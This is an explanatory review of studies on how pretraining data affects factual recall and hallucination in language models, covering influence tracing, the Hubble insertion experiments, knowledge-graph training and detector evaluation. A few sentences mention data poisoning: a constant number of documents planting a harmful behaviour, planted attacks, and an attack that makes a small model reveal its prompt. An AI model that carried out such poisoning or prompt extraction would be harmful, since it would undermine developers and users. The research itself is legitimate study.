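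Even a better search for statements of the fact would miss some relevant documents, because a document can help a model answer without stating the fact. It might teach the meaning of a word in the question, or supply one of two facts that the model has to combine. An alternative is to estimate from the model itself how much training on a given document changes its answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), by Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, does this with gradients, the quantities that determine how each training example adjusts the parameters. The method can search a corpus of over 160 billion tokens for the documents that most influenced a model with 8 billion parameters. Nadkarni and colleagues note as a limitation that such methods may assign high influence to documents that do not contain the relevant information. This could also be useful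 to somebody planning an intervention, since those may be the documents that a text search overlooks. Replacing those documents and training again would show whether the estimate is right.

### Why identical runs give different results

Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the differences between identical runs to the distribution of training across several processors.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Processors that share a sum may combine their partial results in a different order each time. The differences are tiny at first, but they can grow because each training step builds on the one before. *Reproducible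 by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit in a model's initial parameters led to a vastly different final model.

Repeating a stretch of training can change which individual facts a model gets right, even when the documents stay the same. Nadkarni and colleagues selected multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly at the end of the stretch, so its initial accuracy on them was 100 percent. When they repeated the stretch with nothing changed, average accuracy was between 78.0 and 89.8 percent. For the opposite experiment, they selected questions that the model still got wrong at that point, and unaltered reruns answered between 11.9 and 21.3 percent of them correctly. A researcher who compared an altered run with the original run alone would count these changes as effects of the alteration. On SciQ with the smaller model, that comparison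 would have shown a fall of 51.7 points, instead of the 41.5 points measured against unaltered reruns.

Averages over many questions vary less. The standard deviation between the unaltered reruns in the removal experiments was between 0.8 and 4.9 points, so the large effects on SciQ are far greater than chance would explain. Some of the smaller effects are less certain. Dense retrieval lowered the larger model's accuracy on OpenBookQA by 8 points, with a standard error of about 3 points from the variation between runs. This test had only 50 questions, so 8 points is four questions. The smaller model's accuracy on MMLU fell by 3.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.7.

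This noise can be removed, although Nadkarni and colleagues call it irreducible. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model with software that performs every sum in a fixed order, so anyone can repeat any step of the run on different hardware and get exactly the same bits. On six machines with eight processors each, training was about five times slower than with standard software.

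Even if training could be repeated exactly, one altered run would not be enough. Any change to the documents, including an irrelevant one, slightly changes the rest of training, and so changes some of the model's answers. The researcher would need several altered runs, for example with different replacement documents, to separate these incidental changes from the effect of removing the relevant text.

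### The control items

To check for general damage to the model, Nadkarni and colleagues also tested ParaRel facts that they had not selected. They selected at most 371 of the 9,253 facts in the 12 relations for any one experiment and used the rest as controls. Accuracy on the controls hardly changed whether they removed or added documents, so general damage is unlikely to explain the ParaRel results. They report no such control for the multiple-choice questions.

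Most of the control items are facts that the model already knew well or was still far from knowing, and neither kind changes easily. The selected facts, by contrast, had only just become correct, and the reruns suggest that many such answers are fragile. A disturbance unrelated to the documents' content could therefore affect the selected facts without affecting the control items. A stricter design would randomly split the newly learned facts in half and remove the documents for only one half.

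### From early training to finished models

All of the factual replays took place within the first 3,150 steps of training. OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model was eventually trained on 4 trillion tokens, according to Donaghy and colleagues, so the experiments cover a very early part of its training. The replays were run this early because most of the facts learned in the period that Nadkarni and colleagues examined were learned in the first few thousand steps. But facts learned so early are probably common ones, and rare facts are the more likely source of hallucinations.

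The researchers also tested each model as soon as the altered stretch ended. In a full run, later documents would mention many of the same facts again, and the model would probably learn them then. The experiments therefore show that altering the documents about a fact can make a model learn it earlier or later. Finding out whether the finished model would know the fact would require continuing the altered run to the end.

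Accuracy in choosing between options is also only loosely related to hallucination, because the models never wrote their own answers and could not decline to answer. A model that gives a wrong option the highest probability might state that answer in free text, produce another false one or say that it does not know. The score also depends on how the wrong options are chosen. After training on the full Persian corpus, the model that Oji and colleagues tested was correct on 61.6 percent of facts when the wrong options were random, but on only 46.6 percent when they were close to the truth. With random options, a model could often choose correctly by matching a Persian name to an Iranian city.

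The effect on larger models is hard to predict from only two model sizes. Removing documents hurt the smaller model more on SciQ and OpenBookQA, and the larger one more on MMLU. Adding them helped the larger model more on all three, and Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that larger models may generally be easier to improve. However, the larger model's replays ran for 150 steps and the smaller model's for 500, so size was not the only difference. A replay at frontier scale would cost far less than a second full run, but it would require the developer's checkpoints, optimizer states and ordered training data.

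## Adding invented facts to an ordinary corpus

Deletion and replay both depend on an imperfect search for the documents from which a model learns a fact. Invented facts make the search unnecessary. If a researcher inserts a biography of an invented person, Dora Sloan, into the corpus 16 times, the model is trained on her birthplace exactly 16 times, because no other document mentions her. The researcher can also randomly assign invented people to appear 16 times, once or never. This tends to even out differences between the groups in fame and difficulty, which complicated Kandpal and colleagues' comparison of real facts.

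Inserted text still displaces other text unless the corpus grows, although a few million tokens in a hundred billion displace very little. A more serious problem is that an invented fact isn't connected to the rest of the corpus the way real facts are. A model can learn something about Dante's birthplace from pages on Florentine poetry, but it can learn about Dora Sloan's birthplace only from her biography. Teaching an invented fact may therefore take more repetitions than teaching a real one.

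### Pairs of models with and without the insertions

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues) trained pairs of models whose training data differ only by a small amount of inserted text. The standard model in each pair learned from English web pages, and the perturbed model learned from the same pages plus the inserted text. The main experiment has eight models, with a standard and a perturbed version for each combination of model size (1 or 8 billion parameters) and training length (100 or 500 billion tokens).

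The study measures how well a model recognises or reproduces text from its training data, which is called memorisation. It does not count hallucinations. The inserted texts include book passages, court records and benchmark questions. The most relevant to factual knowledge are biographies of invented people, each with a nationality, birthplace, date of birth, university, occupation, email address and random identifier. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They searched the web pages for overlaps with the longer texts and removed 7,540 documents.

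The researchers inserted each text between two documents in a training sequence of 2,048 tokens, then cut the sequence back to that length. The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, which is 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger one. The perturbed models did about as well as the standard ones on general benchmarks.

The biographies that appear zero times are an essential control because a model can predict some details of an invented life without training on it. The researchers chose birthplaces and universities to suit each person's nationality, which even the standard models could sometimes infer from the name. The perturbed models also assigned higher probabilities than the standard models to biographies absent from their training data, because all the biographies follow one template. Comparing inserted and uninserted biographies within the same model removes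 both effects.

This control fails if the uninserted texts are too similar to the inserted ones. In one benchmark, many questions shared their first sentence, and random assignment sent some to the zero-insertion group and others to the 16-insertion group. The standard models answered almost none of the zero-insertion questions correctly, but the perturbed models answered more than half of them correctly. Wei and colleagues concluded that this benchmark was not useful for comparing the two corpus sizes.

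### The same number of insertions in a larger corpus

At the same number of insertions, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the texts less well than the one trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this effect dilution and found it in nearly all of their tests. They plot the curves without printing the values, but they state that the model trained on the smaller corpus could fill in missing biographical details with nearly 100 percent accuracy after 16 insertions when the prompt gave most of the person's other details in their original wording.

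For the larger corpus, they report a more sensitive test, which compares the model's loss on inserted and uninserted biographies. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen inserted biography has a lower loss than a randomly chosen uninserted one. A value of 0.5 means the model's loss does not distinguish the two groups.

| Model, 500 billion tokens | 1 insertion | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
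|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed, 1 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Perturbed, 8 billion parameters | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Standard, 8 billion parameters (saw no biographies) | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

A single insertion in 500 billion tokens had almost no measurable effect on either model. Based on interpolation between the columns, the smaller model needed roughly three times as many insertions as the larger one to reach the same value. The test only detects whether a text is familiar to the model, and a biography can be familiar to a model that can't name the person's birthplace.

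Reusing an insertion count from a small experiment in a large one is risky because the larger corpus dilutes the inserted text. If only a text's share of the corpus mattered, 16 insertions in 100 billion tokens would be equivalent to 80 in 500 billion and 2,400 in 15 trillion, the amount of text used to train Llama 3. A developer who inserted the text only 16 times in the largest corpus might see no effect and wrongly conclude that such text is harmless.

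A larger model partly offsets the dilution caused by a larger corpus. If the model and the corpus both grow sevenfold, dilution alone would require seven times as many insertions, but the larger model would need only about a third of that number, or a little over twice the original count. This estimate is rough at best. Wei and colleagues conclude that relative frequency determines memorisation, but two corpus sizes are too few to establish that the required number of insertions grows in exact proportion to the corpus.

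Besides reducing the text's share of the data, the larger corpus spaced the copies further apart. Sixteen copies spread evenly over 100 billion tokens appear about once every 3,000 training steps, compared with once every 15,000 steps over 500 billion. The model therefore has more time to forget the text between copies and after the last one, and it has more other material to store. Any of these differences could explain the weaker effect.

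Dilution may not apply to every kind of text. Wei and colleagues cite 2025 work by Souly and colleagues, which found that the number of documents needed to plant a harmful behaviour in a model is nearly constant.

### Early and late insertions

Wei and colleagues also trained six models of 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, varying when the inserted texts appeared. Two models received the texts only in the first or second half of training, and the other four only in a single quarter. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them, but when they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorised them better than if they had been spread over the whole run.

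The researchers also tested the models every 2,000 steps on the texts with 256 insertions. Memorisation rose while the insertions continued, peaked when they ended and then declined. The first and last quarters contained the same texts at the same density, so the difference in the finished models must come from timing. Timing may matter because the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, falls towards the end of training. Late text changes the model less, but the text after it also overwrites less of what the model has learned.

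If facts follow the same pattern, Nadkarni and colleagues measured the effect near its peak in their replays, and it might have been much smaller in a finished model.

Bordt and Pawelczyk also observed substantial forgetting. They inserted benchmark questions with their answers early in a training run, then trained on about 150 billion tokens without them. Most of the effect disappeared, but it remained statistically significant for questions that had appeared 144 times and for those that had appeared the fewest times. It was not significant for the questions in between. The researchers attribute this pattern to differences between the groups of questions.

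### Exact copies and paraphrases

A fact on the real web appears in many wordings, whereas the copies of each biography in the main Hubble experiment are identical. Wei and colleagues therefore trained two more models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens in which every copy of a biography was worded differently. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and a program checked that each one contained all the details.

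Whether exact copies or paraphrases worked better depended on the prompt. When the prompt contained the whole original biography except for one detail, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the correct detail from a list 100 percent of the time after training on exact copies, and 89 percent after training on paraphrases. When the prompt gave only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better. The model thus seems to learn a particular sequence of words from exact copies, and a fact it can use in other contexts from paraphrases.

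At 1 billion parameters, however, the model trained on paraphrases could not produce the missing details from the name alone. A researcher who tested only this smaller model could have missed the advantage of paraphrasing in the larger one.

A model may learn some facts in a biography and not others. Given only a name, the models could often produce the email address, which resembles the name, but not the random identifier. They continued with a generic statement instead. A model's answer about one detail is therefore weak evidence of how well it has learned the rest of the document.

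### Ten experiments in one training run

These experiments require a lot of computation. The Hubble project used about 200,000 hours of computation on A100 processors, and most of its conditions have only one training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced the computation needed per question by running ten experiments at once. Their main model, with 1.5 billion parameters, took 15 days to train on a single machine with eight processors.

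The experiments covered invented facts, mathematical word problems, leaked benchmark questions, planted attacks, private strings and other topics. Of the 3.7 billion altered tokens, 2.6 billion were ordinary text from the same source as the rest of the corpus. The remaining 1.1 billion were unusual material and made up about 0.55 percent of the run. The insertions did almost no general damage, judging by the final loss on unseen text, which was 2.610 for the altered model and 2.609 for a baseline with the same starting values and data order.

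The experiment on invented facts asked how often a model has to see a fact in order to learn it. Instead of fixing the number of insertions in advance, Bordt and Pawelczyk used a controller, a program that adjusts the number during training. They started from four texts about invented subjects, used GPT-4.1 nano to write 10,000 paraphrases of each, and prepared four questions per text. The controller then repeated the following steps every 1,000 training steps:

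1. Measure the probability that the model assigns to the correct answers, averaged over the four texts. This is the probe value.
2. Calculate the current target, which rises in a straight line from 0 at the start of training to 0.08 at the end.
3. If the probe value is more than 5 percent below the target, double the number of paraphrases for the next 1,000 steps. If it is more than 5 percent above, halve the number. Otherwise, leave it unchanged.

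Halfway through training, for example, the target is 0.04. If the probe value is 0.03 and the last interval contained 200 paraphrases, the next contains 400. This rule produced spikes at first, so the researchers limited the change per interval to 256 texts after step 19,000 and to 64 after step 59,000.

The final probe value was 0.05, short of the target of 0.08. With no sample questions in the prompt, the model answered 25 percent of the questions correctly, or four of them if the score covers only the 16 probe questions. Bordt and Pawelczyk describe the facts as successfully acquired, but a model that answers three-quarters of the questions incorrectly could still hallucinate often about these subjects.

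The controller inserted 26 million tokens in total, or about 6.5 million for each text, far more than the 16 copies of a short biography that gave nearly perfect scores in Hubble. The results are hard to compare because the Hubble prompts repeated much of the inserted wording and the questions in this experiment did not. Bordt and Pawelczyk also suggest that paraphrases from a small model may be less informative than natural text.

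Another drawback of using the controller to measure how much text a fact requires is that it inserts more text when the model is doing badly. A simple comparison between intervals could therefore associate more text with worse answers. Hubble avoids this problem by assigning insertion counts at random.

### Testing whether the experiments affect one another

Combining experiments is valid only if each one gives the same result as it would alone. Bordt and Pawelczyk define this precisely. Let Y(i, S) be the outcome of experiment i in a training run that contains the set S of experiments. The experiments are independent if, for every experiment i and every set T of the others,

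Y(i, {i}) has the same probability distribution as Y(i, {i} ∪ T).

Testing every combination of ten experiments would take 1,024 full training runs. The researchers instead devised an approximate test that uses about a dozen short runs. They took a checkpoint of the unmodified model after 210 billion tokens and trained it for a few more steps, with about 1 percent of the text coming from a single experiment j. They then measured the change in the outcome of every experiment i, Y(i, {j}) − Y(i, ∅). Another run included text from all the experiments.

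The researchers first tried the method on benchmarks that probably overlap. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points, so the method can detect interactions. The effects they measured between their own ten experiments were all small and statistically insignificant, but the method did not suit one of the ten, an experiment on verbatim memorisation.

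A few steps of extra training might still miss an interaction that builds up slowly over a full run. Bordt and Pawelczyk also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies within their combined run, which is reassuring. Wei and colleagues checked more directly, at a smaller scale, by training three 1-billion-parameter models from scratch, each with only one category of inserted text. The results closely matched those of the model trained with all the categories together.

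Bordt and Pawelczyk advise particular caution when two experiments concern similar behaviour. For example, two experiments that insert facts about people's birthplaces could interfere with each other even if neither affects a mathematics experiment.

### The effect of model size

Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated their run with models of 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The smaller models were less accurate on the invented facts, but even the smallest answered some questions correctly. The effect of leaked benchmark questions also increased with model size.

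An attack that makes the model reveal its prompt worked even at 179 million parameters, but the smallest model did badly on even the simplest mathematical problems after training on the same examples that helped the larger models.

### When new facts damage old ones

The experiments described so far test whether a model learns the inserted facts. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied later training, in which developers teach a pretrained model to answer questions. They tested whether learning new facts at this stage makes the model answer incorrectly about facts it already learned.

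The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a subject studied and a university. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on biographies of 2,000 of these people. They then trained it to answer questions about 1,000 of those 2,000 and kept the other 1,000 for testing. In four altered versions, they replaced all the training questions about one attribute with questions about the 1,000 people missing from the biographies. Questions about the other three attributes still used people in the biographies. Every version was trained on the same number of questions, and the only change was whether the answers to one type of question were new.

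The table gives the percentage of test questions that each version answered correctly. The last column covers questions about real facts from Wikidata, selected because the original model could answer them.

| Attribute taught with new facts | Birth year | Death year | Subject | University | Real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 65.0 | 51.9 | 44.2 | 19.9 |
| Birth year | 25.2 | 61.8 | 51.3 | 43.0 | 17.9 |
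| Death year | 52.1 | 32.2 | 51.1 | 42.6 | 16.8 |
| Subject | 53.9 | 62.7 | 24.4 | 44.5 | 16.5 |
| University | 52.8 | 63.5 | 50.8 | 17.9 | 14.3 |

Accuracy on the affected attribute fell by 29 percentage points on average, to less than half its previous value. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by only 1.5 points on average, possibly because the training data still contained familiar examples of them. Accuracy on real facts, for which the training data contained no such examples, fell by 3.5 points on average.

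Dang and colleagues call these errors factual hallucinations, and most of the wrong responses were probably false claims, since the training questions always had an answer. Even the baseline failed on 35 to 56 percent of questions about the invented people. It had therefore not learned some of the test facts well enough to recall them, so the experiment measures only the increase in errors. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with real facts for training, with average drops of 36.9 percent for the affected type of fact and 3.3 percent for the others.

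### Familiar examples and similar wording

In the main experiment, the affected attribute lost all its familiar examples as it gained new ones. Dang and colleagues therefore varied the share of new facts from 5 to 100 percent. When they kept the remaining familiar examples, accuracy fell slowly at first and then sharply as new facts came to dominate. When they removed the familiar examples, accuracy fell steeply even with few new facts. They conclude that having only unfamiliar examples of a type of fact does more harm than a high proportion of new facts overall. However, removing the familiar examples also leaves fewer training questions of that type, which could explain some of the loss.

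The loss of accuracy spread mainly to questions with similar wording. The researchers trained the model to work out answers from a person's details, such as whether a birth year is odd, and then tested it on altered versions of the same tasks. When training used new facts, accuracy on the original tasks fell by 25.6 percent. On questions with similar wording, it fell by 18.8 percent when the meaning was the same and by 16.6 percent when the meaning was different, such as whether the year is even. On questions with different wording, the drops were 6.7 and 5.9 percent, respectively.

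Hubble reports a related result from pretraining on WinoGrande, a benchmark made of pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. Models that had seen one sentence of a pair with its answer did worse on the other sentence than on sentences from pairs they had never seen. Adding a true statement to the training data can therefore cause errors on a similar question with a different answer.

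### Why the errors occur, and the order of training

Dang and colleagues traced part of the damage to attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly a model draws on each earlier word. After training on new facts, the model paid less attention to the person's name when it began its answer. Without drawing on the name, a model can still produce a plausible year, but it has little basis for choosing the right one.

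To test this explanation, the researchers penalized changes to the attention mechanism's output during training. The penalty substantially reduced errors on the affected attribute and on real facts, but it also lowered accuracy by 3.7 percent when all the training facts were familiar.

The order of the examples also mattered. In another experiment, the model learned from new facts first and then from familiar ones, which made up the last 20 percent of the training data. It did considerably better than a model trained on the same examples in random order, and almost as well on the invented people as a model trained only on familiar facts. Ending with familiar facts helped even when they made up only 5 percent of the data. Because the examples were identical in both orders, their amount and content cannot explain the difference. As in Hubble, the last text in training had a disproportionate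 influence on the model.

The damage also depended on the number of updates to the model. When Dang and colleagues presented the question-and-answer texts as a continuation of pretraining, accuracy on the affected attribute was only 4.8 points lower than in a comparison run with familiar facts. The gap grew to 37 points when they cut the number of texts per update from 16 to 1, which produced many more updates from the same data. With ten times as much data, the gap was 63 points.

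These gaps overstate what to expect from ordinary pretraining, because the texts consisted entirely of questions and answers and all the facts for each affected attribute were new. A web corpus mixes new facts with repeated ones and much other text, so it is closer to the experiments in which familiar examples limited the damage. Dang and colleagues checked their main findings on models no larger than 32 billion parameters.

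## Training only on a knowledge graph

Hubble and the other insertion experiments added a few known facts to a corpus whose remaining content nobody had listed. In August 2024, Hron and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead trained language models from scratch only on a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts in a fixed form. For any answer, they could therefore look up whether it appeared in the training data, how often and in what words.

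### From triplets to training text

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triplet of subject, predicate (the relation) and object, such as "Lake Constance, country, Austria". The same subject and predicate can have several objects. In this example, Germany and Switzerland are also objects because they border the lake too. An object can be the subject of another triplet, as Austria is in "Austria, capital, Vienna", so the triplets connect to form a graph.

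The researchers wrote each triplet as a short string, with the subject first and the object last. The model reads 256 tokens at once, enough for about 20 strings. In a test, the model receives a subject and predicate and has to supply the object.

An answer counts as a hallucination if the object never appears with that subject and predicate in the training set. In the lake example, "Italy" would be a hallucination, while any of the three bordering countries would be correct. Answers about facts kept out of training are checked against the knowledge graph. A true answer that is missing from the graph therefore counts as a hallucination, and an answer that repeats an error in the graph counts as correct. The training text contained only facts, so it included no examples of declining to answer.

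Hron and colleagues divided the data into a fully visible, a partially visible and an invisible set. They trained on the visible sets and used the invisible one to test the models on new facts. They used 1, 10 or 100 percent of the available training data, and the 1 percent set had about 6.5 million triplets. The models had 3.15 million, 25.2 million, 113 million, 403 million or 1.61 billion parameters.

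The table shows how many epochs each length of training amounts to. Dashes mark combinations that the researchers did not run.

| Training steps | 1% of the data | 10% of the data | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 | 1 epoch | – | – |
| 5,200 | 2 epochs | – | – |
| 26,000 | 10 epochs | 1 epoch | – |
| 52,000 | 20 epochs | 2 epochs | – |
| 260,000 | 100 epochs | 10 epochs | 1 epoch |
| 520,000 | 200 epochs | 20 epochs | 2 epochs |

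### Size, training length and amount of data

With the data held fixed, larger and longer-trained models hallucinated less about the facts they were trained on, but the best model trained on the 1 percent set still gave a false object about 5 percent of the time. Low rates required about 20 or more epochs, which means training on each fact at least 20 times. In Hubble, 16 insertions were enough with more detailed prompts.

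Every model hallucinated at least half the time on facts that were not in the training data. Neither model size nor longer training made much difference. When a model answered correctly, it had probably guessed the fact from a name or a predicate.

Among models of the same size trained for the same number of epochs, those trained on a larger part of the graph hallucinated more often about the facts in their own training set.

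Going from the 1 percent to the 10 percent set at 20 epochs multiplies the total tokens, training steps and distinct facts by ten, while each fact still appears 20 times. Longer training otherwise reduced hallucination on seen facts, so the increase probably comes from the extra facts, which have to share the same parameters, rather than the extra steps. Comparing both sets at a fixed 520,000 steps would be harder to interpret, because repetitions per fact would drop from 200 to 20 as the number of facts rose.

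### Why the data effect reverses

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts the opposite. With its published constants, increasing the training data from 1.7 to 17 billion tokens would lower the loss by about 0.51 at any model size, if repeated tokens count the same as new ones.

The results disagree partly because the tests measure different things. Ordinary scaling laws predict loss on unseen text. A larger corpus lowers that loss because the model learns more about language and the world in general. Hron and colleagues instead tested whether a model could reproduce particular facts from its training data.

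Unlike web text, the triplets also state each fact only once per epoch, however large the set is. Ten times as much web text would contain many more mentions of Dante's birthplace, so the model would have more chances to learn it. Adding triplets doesn't repeat the fact and offers little indirect help, since a footballer's date of birth has no bearing on which countries border Lake Constance. Hron and colleagues suggest that more data lowers the loss on ordinary corpora because they contain many repeated facts and other repetitive text that a model need not memorise piece by piece.

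In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models of 20 million to 500 million parameters on facts from a table of ten million companies. At a fixed model size and number of epochs, models could reproduce a smaller share of their training facts as the number of facts grew. But the loss on facts about companies absent from training also fell, following a power law like the one for ordinary text. For example, a model could estimate an unseen company's longitude if the company's name contained a region that also occurred in the training data. Training on more facts can therefore improve a model's guesses about new subjects while making it less reliable on the facts it was trained on.

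Lu and colleagues tested whether a model saves space when one fact follows from another. They trained a model of 41 million parameters both to name a company's legal representative and to name the company from the representative. It memorised about as much as when the two directions concerned different companies, so it seems to have stored each direction separately. Learning one attribute of a company did help the model learn a closely related one, such as the company's type and the code for that type. Facts that a person could deduce from others may therefore still take up extra capacity in a model.

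### How large a model the facts require

Hron and colleagues report that keeping hallucinations to 5 percent or less of the training data takes a model about ten times larger than the compute-optimal size. A rough calculation for the 1 percent set shows what such a comparison involves:

1. At 20 triplets per window, 6.5 million triplets fill 325,000 windows.
2. At 256 tokens per window, that makes about 83 million tokens per epoch.
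3. Twenty epochs give about 1.7 billion tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal model has about 83 million parameters.

The largest models had the lowest hallucination rates. By this calculation, the 403-million-parameter model is about 5 times the compute-optimal size and the 1.61-billion-parameter model about 19 times. The gap shrinks when training lasts longer, because the rule then recommends a larger model:

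| Epochs on the 1% set | Tokens read | Compute-optimal size (calculated) | Largest model relative to this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.7 billion | 83 million | 19 times |
| 100 | 8.3 billion | 416 million | 4 times |
| 200 | 17 billion | 832 million | 2 times |

The calculation also counts the twentieth reading of a triplet the same as the first, but Hoffmann and colleagues derived the rule from training runs of less than one epoch. If only distinct tokens counted, the compute-optimal size would be about 4 million parameters. The factor of ten is therefore best read as a sign that memorising nearly every fact takes far more compute than lowering the average loss.

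Lu and colleagues used the company experiments to make an independent estimate of a model's fact capacity, which they define as the largest number of facts of which it can memorise at least 95 percent. Capacity grew in proportion to model size. It also grew with the number of training epochs, levelling off after about 1,000 epochs. With fewer than about 35 epochs, the models could hardly memorise any set of facts to that standard.

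Lu and colleagues ran similar experiments with Wikidata, a public knowledge base, and estimated that memorising all of its roughly 15 billion facts would take 1 trillion parameters and 100 epochs. That is about 67 parameters per fact. At the same rate, the 6.5 million triplets in the 1 percent set would require about 430 million parameters, which is between the sizes of the two largest models of Hron and colleagues. The full set, with about 650 million triplets, would require about 43 billion. These figures are approximate because the facts differ between the studies and the Wikidata estimate extrapolates linearly from models with at most half a billion parameters. They also apply to models trained only on facts, and learning web text as well would use some of the same parameters.

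### Better on seen facts, worse on unseen ones

Training a model for enough epochs to memorise its training facts can make its answers about other facts worse. Hron and colleagues found signs of this in large models and in those trained for many epochs, and they describe a possible trade-off between performance on the training facts and performance on other facts. The harm was clearer when the models always gave their most probable answer.

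Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, studied a similar effect on a smaller graph of 310,116 triplets. They tested models on facts that were missing from the training data but could be deduced from it. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. The training loss fell steadily as the models grew. After long training, however, the loss on the deducible facts formed a U-shaped curve, lowest at an intermediate model size. The largest models had overfitted, adapting so closely to the training examples that they did worse on new ones.

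Larger models could match the best score on deducible facts if Wang and colleagues used a checkpoint from before overfitting began. But stopping early is unsuitable if the model must also remember its training facts, because memorisation requires the later epochs.

A possible reason for the harm comes from *How do language models learn facts?*, in which Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models, by default with 44 million parameters, on biographies of invented people. They varied the wording of the biographies and tested each model on wordings it had not seen for the person in question. At first the models learned only how common each answer was overall, such as how many people studied at each university. Their performance then plateaued before they began to learn facts about individuals. As soon as they did, they also began to make overconfident predictions about people who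 were not in the training data. A model that has learned to connect names with particular universities apparently also does so for unfamiliar names.

The level period lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. An epoch also lengthens in proportion to that number, so the level period lasts roughly the same number of epochs whatever the population size. This may partly explain why Hron and colleagues needed many passes over their data.

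Facts outside the training data can account for most of a model's hallucinations even if few questions concern them. For example, a model might hallucinate on 5 percent of questions about seen facts and 50 percent of questions about unseen facts. If 90 percent of questions are about seen facts and 10 percent are about unseen facts, the overall rate is 9.5 percent, and more than half of the hallucinations are about unseen facts. Halving the rate on seen facts would lower the overall rate to 7.25 percent, but a rise from 50 to 73 percent on unseen facts would cancel that gain.

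### Temperature

The hallucination rate also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities. At temperature 1, the software picks each token with the probability the model assigns to it. Lower temperatures favour the more probable tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable one.

The best model's 5 percent rate is for temperature 1. At temperature 0, the rate was about 1.5 percent. If both figures describe the same model, at least 70 percent of its false answers at temperature 1 were to questions it would have answered correctly at temperature 0. For those questions, the model had learned a right answer but still assigned some probability to wrong ones.

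When a question has several right answers, lower temperatures make a model miss more of them. Hron and colleagues measured precision, the share of answers that are correct, and recall, the share of the right objects that the model produces at least once. Suppose a model is asked which countries border Lake Constance, and it gives Germany a probability of 50 percent, Switzerland 30 percent, Austria 15 percent and Italy 5 percent. For simplicity, each country is a single token.

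| Temperature | Chance of a false answer | Chance that Austria appears in ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 47% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

At temperature 0, this model never hallucinates about the lake, but it also never outputs "Switzerland" or "Austria". Changing the temperature alone can reduce hallucination by more than half, so a comparison of two training corpora must use the same temperature for both models.

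### Whether larger models' errors are harder to detect

Because hallucinations were hard to eliminate, Hron and colleagues also tested how well a second program, a detector, could recognise those that remained. Each language model generated five objects for every subject-predicate pair in its training data, and the researchers used 90 percent of these answers to train a detector for that model. One version judged the full string of subject, predicate and proposed object, while another judged individual tokens from the model's internal representation of them. Detectors worked better when the researchers adjusted all of the language model's parameters than when they trained only a small output layer on top of the unchanged model.

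The detectors' accuracy, the share of answers they classified correctly, tended to rise with the size of the language model. But this measure is misleading because larger models hallucinate less. If only 5 percent of answers are hallucinations, a detector that never flags anything is right 95 percent of the time.

Hron and colleagues evaluated hallucination detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations, and recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. Making a detector stricter usually raises precision and lowers recall. The curve shows both values at every level of strictness, and a perfect detector has an area of 1. By this measure, detectors did worst on the largest and longest-trained models, and the researchers concluded that larger models' remaining hallucinations are harder to detect.

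This measure depends on how common hallucinations are, although they chose it believing that it does not. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* explains that the area under the precision-recall curve for a detector that guesses at random equals the share of positive cases, which here are the hallucinations. That area would be 0.5 for a model that hallucinates half the time and 0.05 for one that hallucinates 5 percent of the time. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) adds that even the worst possible detector has an area above zero, and that this minimum also changes with the share of positive cases.

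A detector's precision can be much lower on a model that hallucinates less, even if the detector is equally good at telling true answers from false ones. For example, a detector might flag 80 percent of hallucinations and 10 percent of correct answers from any model. Out of 1,000 answers from a model that hallucinates half the time, it flags 400 hallucinations and 50 correct answers, for a precision of 89 percent. Out of 1,000 answers from a model that hallucinates 5 percent of the time, it flags 40 hallucinations and 95 correct answers, for a precision of 30 percent.

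Lower hallucination rates could therefore explain some or all of the reported decline. Hron and colleagues acknowledge that the differing rates strongly affected the detectors and that they did not otherwise adjust for this. The detectors for larger models also had fewer hallucinations to learn from. A fairer comparison would train and test every detector on samples with the same proportion of false answers.

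The decline still matters to anyone who uses such a detector, because having only three in ten alarms correct is a poor result whatever the cause. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) similarly argues that the value of a measure affected by how common positive cases are depends on the context. But the decline does not imply that an individual false answer from a larger model looks more like a true one.

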